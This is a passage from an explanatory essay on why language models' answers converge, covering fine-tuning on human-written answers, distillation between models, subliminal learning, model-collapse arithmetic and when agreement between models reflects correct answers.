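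The table shows how unpredictable the new answers were under the original Llama model (perplexity), and how much the answers differed in wording (from 0 to 100) and in meaning (from 0 to 1). The other models that produced answers are about the same size as the model being trained.

| Answers used for training | 8B: perplexity | 8B: wording | 8B: meaning | 70B: perplexity | 70B: wording | 70B: meaning |
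|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 55.1 | 0.955 | 1.20 | 58.4 | 0.952 |
| One model's | 1.26 | 53.7 | 0.957 | 1.15 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| Four models' | 1.38 | 53.0 | 0.953 | 1.26 | 58.9 | 0.955 |
| People's | 2.68 | 52.1 | 0.968 | 2.41 | 61.5 | 0.970 |

Training on human answers made the models' output far less predictable, but not consistently more varied. For the 8B model, it led to the least varied wording in the table, while for the 70B model it led to the most varied. Models trained on human answers also varied slightly more in meaning, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

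More importantly, each answer in this test responds to a different prompt. The results show whether a model sounds the same across topics, but not whether it would give the same advice to 50 patients who asked the same question. A better test would be to ask each trained model one question many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of many human answers to that question.

Training on human-written targets doesn't guarantee output as varied as human writing. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), models fine-tuned on teaching material written by people still produced output that was 78% more homogeneous than human work by a measure of shared wording, and 30% more by embeddings. The fine-tuned model also exaggerated a common feature of its human examples. About 27% of the human comments on students' essays contained a question, compared with 41.5% of the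 model's.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives more reason for optimism. It found that models can be either less or more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both mismatches. If so, it is worth collecting a varied set of targets, whether from many people or, with more effort, from several models.

### Feedback between generations

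Even if convergence begins in pretraining, model-derived targets could strengthen it from one generation of models to the next, most simply through ordinary distillation. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), distillation raised the similarity between students' answers and their teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama student. The starting values are high because answers to the same prompt are always fairly similar, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed.

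*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. If so, two chatbots could agree partly because one was trained on the other's outputs, or both on a third model's. This possibility makes it difficult to study separate companies' models as independent cases.

A student can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a 2025 paper that Fortier and colleagues cite, Cloud and colleagues had a model with a strong preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A developer who reads every training example could therefore still miss what the student is learning. In 2026, Gisler and colleagues published a paper on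 subliminal learning from faithful paraphrases, which is closer to having a model rewrite a human answer.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning appeared only when teacher and student shared the same or a closely matched base model. It could therefore pass a quirk between versions of one company's model, but it's a poor explanation for why models from 20 different labs all output "oak".

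The third route is model collapse, where models trained repeatedly on model output lose the rarer parts of the original data. It can happen without any judge. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 answers, of which a share $p$ recommend trying diet before tablets. The model reproduces that share exactly, the developer samples 50 new answers from it, and the next model learns only from those. Chance alone changes the share a little each time. If $p'$ is the new share, then on average

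$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) p(1-p)$$

where $n$ is 50 and $p(1-p)$ measures how much the answers disagree. After 50 generations, only 36% of the disagreement is left on average, and eventually one answer disappears for good. Unlike in the majority-vote example, nothing here favors the more popular answer. From a 60–40 split, the minority's answer would take over 40% of the time.

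If the developer keeps all earlier answers, including the original human ones, and adds $n = 50$ new ones each round, the disagreement falls very little. When the collection contains $k$ batches, the latest batch has reduced the disagreement by a fraction of only $1/(nk^2)$ on average. These reductions shrink so fast that nearly 99% of the disagreement remains, however many rounds follow.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that published theory supports the same conclusion for more realistic models. Collapse is inevitable, whatever the model's capacity, if synthetic data replaces all earlier data in each generation, but training can remain stable if synthetic data is added to real data. The paper also cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalized communities may suffer earlier and more severely, because they are often among the rarer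 parts of the data.

Assistants fall somewhere between these cases. Models write nearly all the answers in the published recipes, but each new assistant starts from a base model trained on a great deal of human text. Some developers now use synthetic text in pretraining too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes mixing model-rephrased web pages with the originals to avoid collapse. This precaution is sensible given the theory, but it doesn't test the theory.

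Filtering can also help, but only if the filter uses information the model lacks, as with the annotator in Ye and colleagues' experiments or a program that checks arithmetic. A judge that scores predictable text higher would remove rare answers first and speed up the loss of variety.

Training on model output does not always make a model's answers converge. According to Parikh, DeepSeek trained its V3-0324 chat model partly on the output of R1, another model built on the same base. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories. Its successor V3.2 also has synthetic reasoning in its training history, but it gave eight identical answers in only seven categories and was the third most unusual of the 105 models.

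### When agreement is a good thing

Models sometimes converge on an answer because it is true. If every chatbot tells a patient to eat less salt, the most likely reason is that the advice is right.

Variety among useless answers has little value, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only variety among good answers. By that measure, preference training tends to increase variety. A larger share of the good answers are repeats, but the trained model produces so many more good answers that the number of distinct ones rises. For example, out of 50 answers, a base model might produce 10 good ones, 8 of them distinct, while the trained model might produce 40 good ones, 12 of them distinct.

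Where a program can check answers, researchers can separate the two effects. Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity first among all 16 answers ($D_a$) and then among only the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the lost diversity that removing errors can't explain is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

Acceptable answers made up less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems and 38% on another, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on prompts with precise instructions about format. Most of the variety lost in programming therefore consisted of wrong answers.

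TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the popular answer is wrong. Every model Karouzos and colleagues tested on it was less accurate when they took a majority vote over 16 of its answers than when they used its single best guess. On such questions, agreement between samples is a sign of a shared mistake.

Neither test works for questions without an answer key. For those, researchers could ask specialists to answer before seeing the models' answers. If 95% of physicians would try diet first for this patient and every model gives that answer, the models have probably learned good medicine. If physicians split 60–40 and the models don't, the models' agreement comes from something other than the medical evidence. Researchers could also add a fact that should change the advice, such as that the patient has kidney disease. If the models all still give the same answer,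 they are giving a default answer that doesn't depend on that fact.

For "Name a tree", no such test is necessary, because oak is not a better answer than birch. Stories are harder to assess because some are better than others. Trained Olmo models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's, according to a GPT-4.1 mini judge, but their diversity fell by 63%. Even allowing for the judge's likely bias toward model-written prose, someone who reads one story is probably better off with the trained model, though someone who reads a hundred may notice repeated elements such as the lighthouse.
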